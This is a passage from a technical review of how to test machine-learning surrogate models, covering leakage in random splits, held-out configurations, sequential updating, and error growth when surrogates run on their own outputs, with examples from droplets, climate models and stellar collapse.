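| 83 that score above 0.95 on the random split | −0.56 | −0.65 |

The 16 settings missing from the second row never learned the task. They score near zero under every split, so they sit at the bottom of all three rankings. The weak agreement between the random split and the two stricter splits disappears without them. Among the 83 settings whose training clearly succeeded, those that scored better on the random split tended to score worse on a new phone or person. These 83 lie within 0.05 of each other on the random split, so small differences decide their order there, but noise alone would push the correlation towards zero, not to −0.6. The two stricter rankings agreed with each other, with a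 correlation of 0.89 over all settings and 0.82 without the 16 failures.

The choice of inputs is one cause of the reversal. Platte and colleagues gave some networks the tilt of the phone as well as the magnetic field. In a second mine, adding tilt to the three components of the field raised the median precision by 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 for a new phone and by 0.174 for a new person. Tilt probably helps a network identify which walk a window came from, which is useful only if the same walk is in the training data.

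Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, found a milder version of this with peptides (short chains of amino acids). Their models predict the dose at which a peptide stops *E. coli* from growing, using 11,059 measured sequences. The data doesn't group peptides into families, so they inferred families from sequence similarity. They compared a random split, a split by a standard clustering program, and their own method, which links peptides that are more than about 50% identical, splits the network of links into communities, and drops any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. They matched training set sizes and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

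They scored the models by the correlation between true and predicted values. A small neural network scored higher than a linear model on the random split (0.664 against 0.599) and on the clustered one (0.575 against 0.553). On their own split the two were about level, at 0.505 and 0.516, so choosing the network for its lead on the random split would have gained nothing on new families.

### Sorting rows and splits by distance

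Training on a different set of rows changes the model as well as the test, so it is hard to attribute a gap to the test rows alone. Lavertu and colleagues avoided this by keeping each model and its training data the same and grouping the test peptides from one random split by similarity to the nearest training peptide. The network's correlation was 0.729 on the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and 0.498 on the 231 that were at most 50% identical. The linear model's correlations were 0.631 and 0.448.

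The network's correlation on the random split's distant peptides, 0.498, is close to its 0.505 on the strict split. The random split therefore contained a fair estimate for new families, but close relatives so outnumbered the distant peptides that the average didn't reflect it. Sorting the rows takes very little effort, and a team can do it with a model it has already trained. The estimate is rough because it comes from 231 rows of one split, and because a correlation also depends on how widely the true values in a subset vary.

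Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, graded the splits instead of the rows. The task is to separate a picture into the colours of its surfaces and the light that falls on them, and the data are frames from 23 scenes of an animated film. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ decibels (dB), so a loss of 3 dB doubles the squared error. For surface colours, the same network scored

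- 17.65 dB when Woo split the frames at random,
- 17.28 dB when it trained on the earlier frames of each scene and predicted the later ones,
- 16.16 dB when the test scenes were entirely new.

The full drop of 1.49 dB means the squared error is about 1.4 times as large. Only a quarter of the drop appears when the network has to predict later frames. Characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene, so a split by time can look strict and still leave the test configuration in the training data. In a separate comparison of three architectures, scores were 1.6 to 2.0 dB higher on random frames than on new scenes, so the effect was not specific to one network.

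### What sets the size of the gap

The criterion from the previous section implies that the gap grows as the differences between configurations increase relative to the variation within each one. The port records are at one extreme because nothing varies within a visit, and flights of a small drone are close to the other. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained a network to predict how a 27-gram drone moves, then replaced a quarter of its 16,000 training windows with windows from the test flights. About 90% of the replacements fell inside the segments used for testing.

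The error in position after one second fell by only 12%, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.074 to +0.001 metres, so the result did not meet the standard Shulman had set in advance. The differences at half a second (18%) and two seconds (10%) had intervals that excluded zero. A likely reason for the small gap is that every flight used the same type of drone, whose physics does not change between flights. An earlier exploratory run showed a much larger gap, but its two training sets were not comparable and its validation data could include test flights, and such flaws can exaggerate the effect of leakage.

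The gap also depends on how precisely the inputs identify the configuration. Pacheco and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the average stay of the training rows with the same port, berth and mooring date. The table contains no model of shipping, but it scored an R² of 0.995 on the random split and about 0 on new visits. Their random forest had the port and the berth but only the month, and it scored 0.82 on the random split. Removing the exact date therefore reduced the leak but did not eliminate it, because the remaining columns together still identified many of the visits.

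Flexible models and long training can widen the gap, as the neural network's loss of its lead on new peptide families suggests. Woo compared splits using short training runs. Earlier versions of the project, trained for longer on random frames, reached about 29 dB, while the fully trained network reached 16 dB on new scenes. The 13 dB difference is twentyfold in squared error, although this was not a controlled comparison.

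The gap depends on the combination of table, split and model, so you can't correct a published random-split score by subtracting a standard amount. The only reliable way to learn the gap for a particular surrogate is to run both tests.

### What a held-out configuration leaves untested

A held-out-configuration test is often noisy because its precision depends on the number of configurations, not the number of rows. Woo had about five test scenes. The scores for light and shadow on new scenes had a standard deviation of 2.1 dB between runs, nearly as large as the 2.4 dB gap between random frames and new scenes. The R² of 0.20 for new port visits had a standard deviation of 0.14 over 25 random splits.

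The held-out configurations also come from the same table as the others. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (2026) discusses surrogates of gas simulations, where researchers usually vary each parameter in small steps. If they hold out a setting from the middle of the sweep, the training set still contains close neighbours on both sides. The paper recommends also holding out the extreme values of each parameter and reporting that error separately from the error on new geometries. A surrogate may interpolate well between known devices but fail on one wider than any of them.

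These tests also cannot reproduce changes that happened after the researchers collected the data. Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a phone that had not been on sale during the first campaign, carried by someone who had contributed no training data. For their best set of inputs, the median precision was 0.422 on the 42 classes they could still reach, compared with 0.656 in the original test with a new person. The networks assigned 18% of the new readings to parts of the mine that were no longer accessible.

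Some of this loss comes from the labels, because the original markers were gone and Platte and colleagues had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. When they also counted an adjacent stretch of gallery as correct, precision was 0.636. The mine's magnetic field may also have changed, but they could establish only that this effect was at most 23 percentage points.

In all of these tests, the surrogate also predicts every row for a new configuration at once. A laboratory working on a new device, as in Zhang's droplet experiments, can instead correct the surrogate after each measurement.

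## What does testing one configuration at a time, in sequence, add?

Suppose a laboratory trains a surrogate on devices A, B and D, then tests it on the three rows of device C. The laboratory can query the rows in the order 8, 9, 10 or 10, 8, 9, but the surrogate returns the same prediction for each row, so the average error is the same. A sequential test therefore gives the same score as a held-out-configuration test when the surrogate is fixed, keeps no memory of earlier queries and receives correct inputs.

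*Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida, 2026) tested models that recognise actions in videos. It presented the same test videos in four orders: shuffled, one class after another, with the first half of every class before any second half, and in batches that each contained a single class. The order does not affect the accuracy of a frozen model, but it does affect models that adjust themselves during the test. On one of two tasks, it also changed which method was most accurate. BATCLIP, an existing method, was slightly ahead on shuffled videos, but the paper's new method was far ahead on the three structured orders.

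The order of the tests matters when the surrogate keeps a state, when someone updates it with new measurements, or when it takes its own earlier outputs as inputs. The next section covers this last case.

### Surrogates that keep a state

A stateful surrogate carries information from one query to the next, such as a running average of its inputs. Most of the evidence on such models comes from test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts to its test inputs without seeing the correct answers. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *NOTE* that earlier methods assumed independent test inputs, although a self-driving car, for example, receives long runs of similar ones. When they tested on correlated inputs, most existing methods failed badly.

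A droplet surrogate could fail in the same way. It might rescale each flow ratio by the average of recent ones. If the laboratory then runs device C at a ratio of 8 all day, the surrogate will soon treat 8 as ordinary rather than high. A shuffled test would mix the ratios and keep the running average representative.

The number of inputs that arrive together can matter as much as their order. In one of the experiments by Sacilotti and colleagues, a method called ST2ST reached 79.7% accuracy when videos arrived in pairs but 17.2% when they arrived singly. The accuracy of another method, BATCLIP, fell from 89.0% to 66.4% under the same change. If a surrogate adapts to incoming inputs, a laboratory that queries it one row at a time should therefore test it the same way.

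Keeping a state can also improve predictions as a test goes on. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) reports accuracy on each tenth of the test stream for an image classifier that accumulates statistics. On flower photographs, the classifier got 62% right in the first tenth, 73% in the second, and between 68% and 75% in each of the others. On a second dataset, its accuracy moved between 51% and 62% with no clear trend. An overall average would not distinguish these two patterns.

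Shuffling can even make the score too low. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that combines each prediction with what the preceding inputs make likely. For example, if a wildlife camera has just recorded several deer, the next picture probably shows a deer too. Shuffling the pictures destroys that information and would hide the method's advantage.

### The error after each measurement

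Many users of surrogates learn the true value soon after each prediction, from a measurement or a simulation. They can test the surrogate sequentially, updating it after every row. Researchers who work with data streams call this prequential or test-then-train evaluation.

The random-intercept example, with an offset variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, shows what such a test measures. Suppose a laboratory starts work on a new configuration and measures the true value after each prediction. The earlier calculation for 16 rows works for any number of measurements $m$, and the expected squared error of the estimated offset is

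$$\frac{4 \times 1/m}{4 + 1/m} = \frac{4}{4m+1},$$

and the next row adds its own noise, so the expected squared error of the next prediction is $1 + 4/(4m+1)$. This also gives the right answer for $m = 0$.

| Rows already measured | Expected squared error of the next prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 1.06 |
| 19 | 1.05 |

The held-out-configuration test and the random row split give two points on this curve, at 0 and about 16 measurements. The sequential test adds the points between them, and its average over all 20 rows is 1.36.

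That average depends on how many rows the laboratory takes from each configuration. With the same surrogate, it is 2.16 over the first 5 rows and 1.09 over 100, because the first prediction has a large error that later rows dilute. Haug and colleagues (2022) say in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that prequential evaluation gives a more pessimistic estimate than a separate test set because it counts the poor early predictions. Whether it is too pessimistic depends on the deployment. If a laboratory takes 20 rows from each device, its average error will be 1.36, and 1.06 is too low an estimate. If it takes thousands, the early errors hardly matter.

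The curve also shows the size of the first error separately from the time needed to recover. If the offsets had a variance of 400 instead of 4, the first error would be 401, but the second would be about 2. With either variance, the error comes within 10% of the noise after ten measurements. Recovery is quick because a new configuration differs from the old ones only by a constant. A new device may instead change how diameter responds to flow, and then a few rows at one flow ratio give little information about another.

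For the same reason, a sequential test on real data should use the order in which rows will arrive. All rows are equally informative in the random-intercept model, but not in the droplet table. There, measurements of device A at flow ratios of 2 and 16 allow interpolation at 8, while measurements at 2 and 4 require extrapolation.

True values can also arrive late, as *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) notes. If a laboratory sends its samples away and must make three more predictions before each result returns, the first four predictions each have an error of 5, and the average error over 20 rows rises from 1.36 to 1.95. A test that reveals each value immediately would not show this increase.

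*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes variants that process rows in blocks. The training data can grow with each block, or a sliding window can drop old blocks when conditions change and the oldest data no longer apply. Testers can also leave a gap between the training and test blocks to make them more independent. If a surrogate's measurements arrive late, the natural gap is as long as the delay.

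### Averages over rows and over configurations

An average over rows can hide a large error on a configuration with few rows. For example, it could hide a 30% error on a configuration with 50 rows if nine others had 1,000 rows each and an error of 2%.

- Averaged over rows, the error is (9,000 × 2% + 50 × 30%) / 9,050, or 2.15%.
- Averaged over configurations, it is (9 × 2% + 30%) / 10, or 4.8%.
- For the worst configuration, it is 30%.

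The average over rows is the right estimate if future queries will be spread across the configurations in the same proportions as the recorded rows. For a laboratory that expects a new configuration, the average over configurations is usually closer to what it needs, because the number of rows recorded for each past configuration has little bearing on the next device. Neither average shows that one configuration in ten is unusable.

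In a real example, Zhang rebuilt the published droplet surrogate, a gradient boosting model (a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones). On 15 random 80/20 splits of the 868-row table, the mean absolute percentage error was 5.27%, close to the published 5.4%. On 64 rows from four other sources in the literature, the same 15 models had an error of 10.97%, about twice as high.

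A single model trained on all 868 rows did about as well on the external data, with an average error of 11.26% over rows. Its error was 8.35% and 8.78% on the two largest sources, which have 24 and 20 rows, and 16.29% and 19.41% on the two smallest, which have 14 and 6. Averaged over sources, the error is 13.21%. The 19.41% is a rough estimate because it comes from only six rows.

Splitting the original table by device geometry would have forecast the external error better than the random split did. Across 30 such splits, the error averaged 11.69%, although single splits ranged from 6.4% to 23.6%. In the random splits, 99.5% of the test geometries also appeared in training.

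*A physics-informed uncertainty-aware surrogate for $p$-$n$ junction diodes* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of its test results by resampling whole diodes instead of single voltages, because the voltages recorded for one diode lie on a regular grid and are not independent draws.

### How many measurements a new laboratory needs

Zhang also measured error curves on real data, using six public tables on droplets and the tiny lipid particles that carry drugs. Zhang held out one group of rows at a time, such as the rows for one device, surfactant or laboratory. This gave 107 groups of at least 12 rows, each standing in for a new laboratory.

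For each group, Zhang

1. trained a surrogate on the rest of the table;
2. revealed a few randomly chosen rows of the group;
3. updated the surrogate by adding small trees that correct its errors, giving the old rows a tenth of the weight of the new ones;
4. measured the error on the rows of the group that were still hidden.

Zhang repeated this with 100 random draws for each number of revealed rows, up to 20, and took the median error. A surrogate counted as usable when this median was at most 1.25 times the error from grouped cross-validation on the rest of the table, which a careful developer could have reported before seeing the new group.

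| What is new | Groups | Usable within 20 measurements | Measurements after which 90% of groups were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid or surfactant | 33 | 94% | 5 |
| Composition of the particles | 11 | 91% | 5 |
| Laboratory or source publication | 29 | 90% | about 11 |
| Device | 30 | 40% | more than 20 |
| All 107 groups | 107 | 76% | more than 20 |

The last row includes four groups with a new emulsion type or preparation method, of which half became usable.

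A new device was much harder to correct for than a new fluid, but part of the difference comes from the definition of usable. Cross-validation errors were low in the 868-row table, with a median of 5.4% for the device groups, so the error for a typical device had to fall below about 7% to count as usable. The median for the fluid and surfactant groups was 25.6%, which allowed an error of about 32%.

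The 94% for new fluids and surfactants is also uncertain. In two of the tables, repeated measurements with identical inputs vary by more than the largest error that counted as usable. Under Zhang's protocol, no surrogate should get credit for an error below this noise level, but the analysis did not apply the rule. Under a strict reading of the rule, only 27% of the fluid and surfactant groups became usable, and 55% of all groups. These figures are uncertain too, because the noise estimates rest on three and four sets of repeated measurements.

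The number of measurements needed was still predictable enough to help with planning. Zhang set a budget for each type of change using all the tables except one, then applied it to that one. Among groups that ever became usable, this wasted about 5 measurements per group, compared with 18 for a laboratory that always planned for 20. The budget was too small for 14% of these groups.

One group of 87 rows shows the whole curve. All of them use the surfactant Triton X-100, and the surrogate had trained only on other surfactants. Its error was 19.9% with no measurements, 8.9% after two, 7.6% after five and 4.2% after twenty. The same type of model scores 3.9% on random splits of the same table, so the curve runs from the held-out error almost to the random-split error, as in the worked example. The new surfactant did more than shift the predictions by a constant factor. When Zhang corrected only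 for such a factor, two measurements reduced the error to 13.9%, compared with 8.9% above.

These replays reveal rows in random order, so they show how much a given number of measurements helps, but not how the order in which they arrive matters. A real campaign may start with several similar rows, and its model may learn more slowly as a result.

Some new configurations need very little correction. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) tests a surrogate on a new family of plasma shapes. The surrogate predicts the stability of the edge of a fusion plasma. Its error fell only from 0.0138 with 30 simulations of the new family to 0.0122 with all 6,999 available. Achieving half of that improvement took 119 simulations chosen at random, or 107 chosen using the surrogate's own uncertainty.

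### Updating can matter more than the choice of model

In another set of replays, Zhang searched for a droplet or particle within 10% of a target size, letting the surrogate choose which row to measure next. A surrogate that updated after every measurement needed 2.80 measurements on average, compared with 3.79 for one that never updated. Measuring two random rows before the search raised the updating surrogate's average to 3.31.

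Zhang then multiplied every measurement by 0.8 or by 1.2 to imitate a badly calibrated instrument. The updating surrogate adjusted to the error and needed about 3.2 measurements in both cases. A model that had trained on all the true values of the new group, but never updated, needed only 1.23 measurements with an accurate instrument. It needed 7.28 when the readings were 20% too low and 5.81 when they were 20% too high.

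The updating surrogate did not help on groups from a new laboratory or publication. It needed 3.52 measurements there, while picking rows at random would have needed 3.18.

Random splits also did not show which type of model was best. Zhang compared six types on the table that includes Triton X-100, first with random splits and then by holding out one whole surfactant group at a time.

| Model | Error on random splits | Error on new surfactants |
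|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 3.65% | 16.60% |
| Gradient boosting | 3.91% | 10.24% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 5.12% | 20.89% |
| Random forest | 5.32% | 9.07% |
| Single neural network | 5.35% | 21.16% |
| Quantile forest (a random forest that predicts a range) | 6.39% | 9.85% |

The Gaussian process came first on random splits and fourth on new surfactants, and the quantile forest went from last to second. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.14. Zhang found the same problem in three other tables, where the correlations for six held-out groups ranged from −0.77 to 0.37. With only six models, each correlation is imprecise, but none supports choosing a model by its random-split score. Platte and colleagues had found the same problem with 112 settings of a single type of network.

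The random-split ranking was no better at predicting which models would find the target fastest. Zhang compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and it averaged 0.08 over the 107 groups. Even ranking the models by their error on the new group itself, before any updates, gave only weak agreement with their ranking in the search (0.23).

Updating the models removes much of the difference between them, so there is less difference for any earlier ranking to predict. Without updates, the average number of measurements ranged from 3.10 for the quantile forest to 4.73 for the Gaussian process. With updates, it ranged from 2.80 for gradient boosting to 3.41 for the Gaussian process. A held-out-configuration test therefore isn't enough to choose between models that the laboratory will keep correcting, and the laboratory has to test them with the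 corrections.

### Windows of time

When the rows are successive moments of a simulation, a sequential test must also specify how often the surrogate sees the true state. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky, 2026) addresses this for a surrogate that predicts the highest surface temperature of a steel plate at each of the next five time steps as a laser moves over it. The surrogate's inputs are the planned laser power and path, the current peak temperature, and the current temperatures at the places the laser will reach next.

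Halilovic and colleagues trained the model on windows from 320 simulations. Each simulation has 401 recorded states, and a new window starts at every step, which gives 395 windows per simulation and about 126,000 in total. They shuffled the windows and set aside 20% for validation, so the training set contained near-copies of the validation windows, as with the overlapping windows from the silver mine. They considered this kind of test inadequate for measuring accuracy.

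The main test used new simulations with new power profiles, cut into windows that do not overlap. The surrogate starts each window from the true state and predicts all five temperatures before it is given any more true values. Because the surrogate is fixed and starts each window from correct inputs, overlapping test windows would not by themselves bias the average error. Using new simulations avoids test windows that are near-copies of training windows, and keeping the windows separate ensures that each true temperature counts only once.

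The surrogate's root mean squared error was 3.7 K on a vertical scanning path and 4.9 K on a spiral. Both paths were in the training data, but with other power profiles. On a diagonal path that was not in the training data, the error was 13.0 K. The largest single errors on the three paths were 28 K, 35 K and 80 K, respectively.

The window's length also affects the score. When Halilovic and colleagues trained versions that predict different numbers of steps, the error on the diagonal path fell from 20.2 K with three-step windows to 9.8 K with ten-step windows. They attribute part of this drop to the test protocol, since a model with longer windows returns to the true state less often. The advantage of long windows disappeared when a controller used the surrogates, so scores from windows of different lengths are not directly comparable.

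An average over a sequence can also hide the error at the moment that matters. Halilovic and colleagues trained a second surrogate on the same number of simulations, 40% of which used paths with many sharp corners. On the diagonal path, its average error was 14.2 K, slightly worse than the first surrogate's 13.0 K. They then had a controller use each surrogate to choose the laser power, aiming to keep the plate below 800 K.

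With the first surrogate, the plate reached 851 K at a sharp corner, where the laser turned back into metal it had just heated and the surrogate's prediction was 91 K too low. With the second, the plate peaked at 801.4 K. Under random power profiles, the plate is rarely near the limit when the laser reaches a corner, so this situation had little effect on the average error. The controller keeps the plate near the limit all the time, so the situation occurs at every sharp corner.

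## Why can an accurate surrogate fail when it runs on its own outputs?

In the tests described so far, the surrogate received a correct state before every prediction, or at least every few steps. Inside a simulation, it may receive only one correct state, at the start. Each output then becomes part of the next input, along with its error. The surrogate can magnify that error, and the error can also lead to states absent from its training data.

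### How errors accumulate

Suppose the true system turns a state $x_n$ into the next state $x_{n+1} = F(x_n)$. The surrogate $G$ starts from the same state but then works from its own outputs, so $\hat{x}_{n+1} = G(\hat{x}_n)$. Adding and subtracting $G(x_n)$ splits the difference between the two into a pair of terms:

$$\hat{x}_{n+1}-x_{n+1} = \big[G(\hat{x}_n)-G(x_n)\big] + \big[G(x_n)-F(x_n)\big].$$

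The right-hand bracket is the one-step error, which a test on stored rows measures. Let $\varepsilon$ be its largest size. The left-hand bracket is the effect of giving the surrogate a wrong state. Suppose that two inputs a distance $d$ apart always give outputs at most $L \cdot d$ apart. Then this bracket is at most $L$ times the current error. If $E(n)$ is the size of the error after $n$ steps,

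$$E(n+1) \le L\,E(n) + \varepsilon.$$

Mathematicians call $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the surrogate. Starting from no error, the bound is $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$ after two and $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon$ after three. After $n$ steps the sum is

$$E(n) \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $n\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. The table gives the bound for three surrogates that all have a one-step error of 0.01.

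| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 26 |

Tests of single predictions cannot distinguish these surrogates, and a ten-step test would barely do so. When $L$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step, and the error bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is 0.2 here, however long the run.

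The actual error can be much smaller than the bound when the one-step errors point in different directions. With $L = 1$, a hundred errors of 0.01 that all point the same way add up to 1. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

In *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this bound to a surrogate of an oil field. The surrogate predicts the pressure and the shares of oil, water and gas in 113,344 grid cells, over 30 steps that cover nine years. For gas, they put $L$ at about 1.15 and $\varepsilon$ at about 0.003. Over 30 steps, these values give a bound of 1.3, compared with 0.09 if $L$ were 1.

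When a surrogate trained only on single steps ran on its own outputs, its R² was 0.96 for oil but only 0.38 for gas. Gas moves through the rock in sharp fronts, where small errors tend to grow. A version trained on its own multi-step runs, with a penalty for violating the flow equations, kept its R² for gas above 0.90.

An accurate surrogate of a chaotic system, such as a turbulent fluid, cannot have a small $L$, because the system itself magnifies small differences and the surrogate must do the same. Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, note that $L$ is then at least $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\lambda$ is the rate at which small differences grow in the true system. They trained their networks further on multi-step runs, which improved long runs but reduced one-step accuracy.

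The networks lost ground to larger models as the runs got longer. Across eight simulation benchmarks, the 9.5-million-parameter network's average rank worsened from 1.94 for single steps to 2.38 for steps 1 to 20 and 3.00 for steps 21 to 60. Its best long-run results were on systems that aren't chaotic, such as sound waves.

### States that are missing from the training data

The $L$ in the bound has to hold for every state the surrogate receives as input, including wrong ones, but the training data constrain the surrogate only on true states.

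Suppose two identical metal blocks cool side by side, each losing a tenth of its excess temperature per step. In every recorded run the blocks start equally hot, so their excess temperatures $x$ and $y$ are always equal. A surrogate that predicts $1.9x - y$ for the first block and $0.9y$ for the second is exactly right on every row, because $1.9x - y$ equals $0.9x$ whenever $x = y$. Its error would be zero even on a held-out run.

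But if the temperatures ever differ by $d$, this surrogate makes them differ by $1.9d$ at the next step, so a rounding error of a millionth of a degree grows to more than one degree in 22 steps. In the true system, the difference would shrink. Infinitely many formulas fit the recorded rows equally well, so we can't identify the correct one from the data.

Physical variables often move together like this, though less perfectly. A surrogate that trains on true states and then runs on its own predictions therefore shifts the distribution of its inputs. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (Liu, Zanna and Bruna, 2026) distinguishes the error after one step that starts from a true state from the difference between the states the surrogate eventually settles into and the true ones.

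Some researchers argue that reducing a surrogate's one-step error tends to increase its drift over a long run, and vice versa. The best one-step prediction uses every detail of the current state, but when the model runs on its own outputs, some of those details are wrong. Adding noise to the current state during training makes the model rely less on those details, so it drifts less but predicts each step less accurately.

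Climate models provided early examples of this problem. These models divide the atmosphere into columns, often 100 km wide or more, too wide to represent individual clouds. Researchers therefore train surrogates on finer simulations to predict how clouds heat and moisten each column. The rest of the climate model moves air between columns and returns the new state to the surrogate.

Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, compared a random forest with a neural network in this role. The network had the higher R² at every height in the atmosphere. But inside the climate model it crashed after about seven days, though its forecasts were good until then. The forest completed the ten-day run but gradually made the air too dry. A forest can only return averages of outputs from its training data, so an unfamiliar input cannot make it predict an extreme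 value.

In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) found unfamiliar states in their own runs. They trained networks with and without a rule from cloud physics, in which the network predicts the total amount of cloud and the temperature determines how much is liquid and how much is ice. Overall, the offline R² was similar with and without the rule, although the rule helped with liquid cloud at high altitude.

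In year-long simulations, however, the temperature error could exceed 10 K without the rule. Those simulations contained liquid cloud at heights too cold for liquid water, which never occurs in the training data, and the network failed to remove it. With the rule and a second one that deletes clouds above a certain height, the error stayed around 2 K. Offline scores could not measure the benefit of the second rule, because Hu and colleagues applied it only during the simulation.

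### The neutrino surrogate in a running simulation

Thümmler and Kuroda trained a surrogate for the collapse of a massive star. It reached an R² of 0.98 for the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) and between 0.87 and 0.94 for the changes in radiation, energy and momentum, but it crashed the simulation within two steps.

A stricter offline test gave some warning. Thümmler and Kuroda simulated the same star on a finer grid and tested the network on that run. R² was still 0.90 to 0.98 for the electron fraction but only 0.06 to 0.32 for the energy change.

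The change in the matter's energy was nearly impossible to learn. In 59% of 100,000 recorded updates the energy did not change, and in the rest the change was tiny. The network's error was about 5,500 times the typical change. The code then calculates the density from the energy and other quantities, and a 5% error in energy reduces the density a hundredfold within a step or two.

Thümmler and Kuroda solved this by having their network predict the electron fraction and the entropy instead of the energy. The code then computes the energy from them using the equation of state (the physical relation between these quantities). With this change, the simulation lasted 102 steps, but the star needs 53,203 to reach the bounce, when its core hits nuclear density and rebounds.

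The remaining failure was a slow drift in the electron fraction. The true value barely changes early in the collapse, but the network changed it by a small amount in the same direction at each step. The predicted value fell from 0.443 to 0.384, and the core contracted too fast. Thümmler and Kuroda found that the states the network visited were 73 times farther from their nearest neighbours in the recorded data than real states are from each other. The entropy reached 62, although its maximum in the real data was 7.8.

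More data from true simulations did not help. A network trained on 2.3 million records from all parts of the star still crashed after about 100 steps, because no true simulation passes through the states the network reached.

### Five seeds and fourteen networks

The star simulation uses no random numbers, so it always crashes at the same step if the network and code are the same. But training depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, so Thümmler and Kuroda trained several designs with five seeds each.

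- A narrow network, trained only on the two densest cells, survived 70, 73, 75, 89 and 102 steps.
- A broad network, trained on 128 cells across the whole star, survived 13, 21, 21, 26 and 29 steps.

The narrow networks always failed in the outer region, which they had never trained on, and the broad ones always failed in the dense core. With a single seed, doubling the width of the broad network and giving the core more weight in training had both looked harmful. With five seeds, the median was 22 steps for each change, compared with 21 for the original design.

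Rounding can affect a run as much as the random seed does. Thümmler and Kuroda ran the same trained network in two implementations whose outputs differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵ per call. One ran past 2,000 steps, while the other crashed at step 293 each time they repeated the run.

Offline error also failed to rank the networks by how long they survived when run on their own outputs. Fourteen networks were scored on a common test set that none of them had trained on, and their one-step error in the electron fraction was compared with the number of steps they survived. If smaller errors meant longer survival, the Spearman correlation would be negative. It was +0.73, so the less accurate networks tended to last longer.

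That result came from pooling two families of networks. The narrow networks had larger errors on the common set, which includes regions they had never trained on, and also survived longer. For example, the narrow design had an error of 0.150 and a median survival of 75 steps, compared with 0.023 and 21 steps for the broad one. Pooling two such groups produces a strong correlation even if error and survival are unrelated within each group. When Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for family, the correlation was −0.04.

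Two versions of one network had offline errors that differed by only 3%, but when run on their own outputs, one lasted 56 steps and the other 397.

### What the remedies achieved

Thümmler and Kuroda tried several ways to lengthen the runs before the bounce. The rows of the table build on each other, except the last, which is a separate approach.

| Change | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Predict every output directly | 2 |
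| Compute the energy from the equation of state | 102 |
| Add states that the network visits to its training data, and use the latest network | 150, 116, 286, 163 (four rounds) |
| Keep the best network instead, and favour recently visited states | 557 |
| Penalise strong responses to the network's own earlier outputs | 1,086 (median of five seeds) |
| Leave the state unchanged wherever the true change is negligible | at least 12,000 |

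Adding the states that a surrogate visits in its own runs to the training set addresses the missing data. Thümmler and Kuroda ran the simulation with the network, recorded the states it reached, used the exact solver to compute the correct output for each, and retrained the network. Using the newest network after every round gave erratic results, so they kept the best one.

The penalty on strong responses is a way to reduce $L$. Used alone, the penalty lengthened runs by about 36% without harming one-step accuracy. The first run that combined it with the visited states lasted 2,625 steps, but runs with five new seeds lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps, so the first result was probably lucky.

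Leaving the state unchanged reproduced the core density to six significant figures. However, this only switches the network off where there is nothing to calculate, so it saves no time. The dense phase, where the network would be needed, comes later.

Training on eight-step runs made no difference, because those runs followed a single recorded collapse and never reached the states where the network later failed. Calling the exact solver at every 50th step did not help either, because by then the drift had spread through the whole state.

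Thümmler and Kuroda think common remedies such as adding noise to the training inputs address the wrong problem. Those methods suppress random errors, but much of this network's error is a consistent bias. In their tests, the average signed error was about 25% to 85% of the average absolute error, and it would be close to zero if the errors were random. Networks trained on five different stars had the same bias.

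A remedy that works in one phase can also do harm in another. After the bounce, adding visited states made all five networks worse, and the average run fell from 64 steps to 6. Pushforward training, in which the network learns to predict from its own slightly wrong outputs, made no difference before the bounce but extended a run after it from 31 steps to 65. The crash in that longer run began in a region unlike the two cells in the network's training data.

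### A run that survives can still be wrong

Thümmler and Kuroda also made a simulation that never crashed, with an uncertainty gate, which sent cells that looked unlike the training data to the exact solver. The exact solver handled 99.88% of the cells and the network handled the rest.

For about 600 steps, the density at the centre of the star stayed within 0.2% of its value in a run that used only the exact solver. The error then grew linearly, by about 0.0037 percentage points per step, and reached −19.9% at step 6,000. The recurrence can produce linear growth when $L$ is 1 and the errors share a direction. The run did not crash, so it would have passed a test that only counted crashes.

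Calling the exact solver less often gave an even more misleading result. In a post-bounce experiment, the network updated the matter at every step, and the exact solver calculated the radiation every 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The version that used the solver at every step crashed. The others reached the end of the test, but with densities eight to nine orders of magnitude too low.

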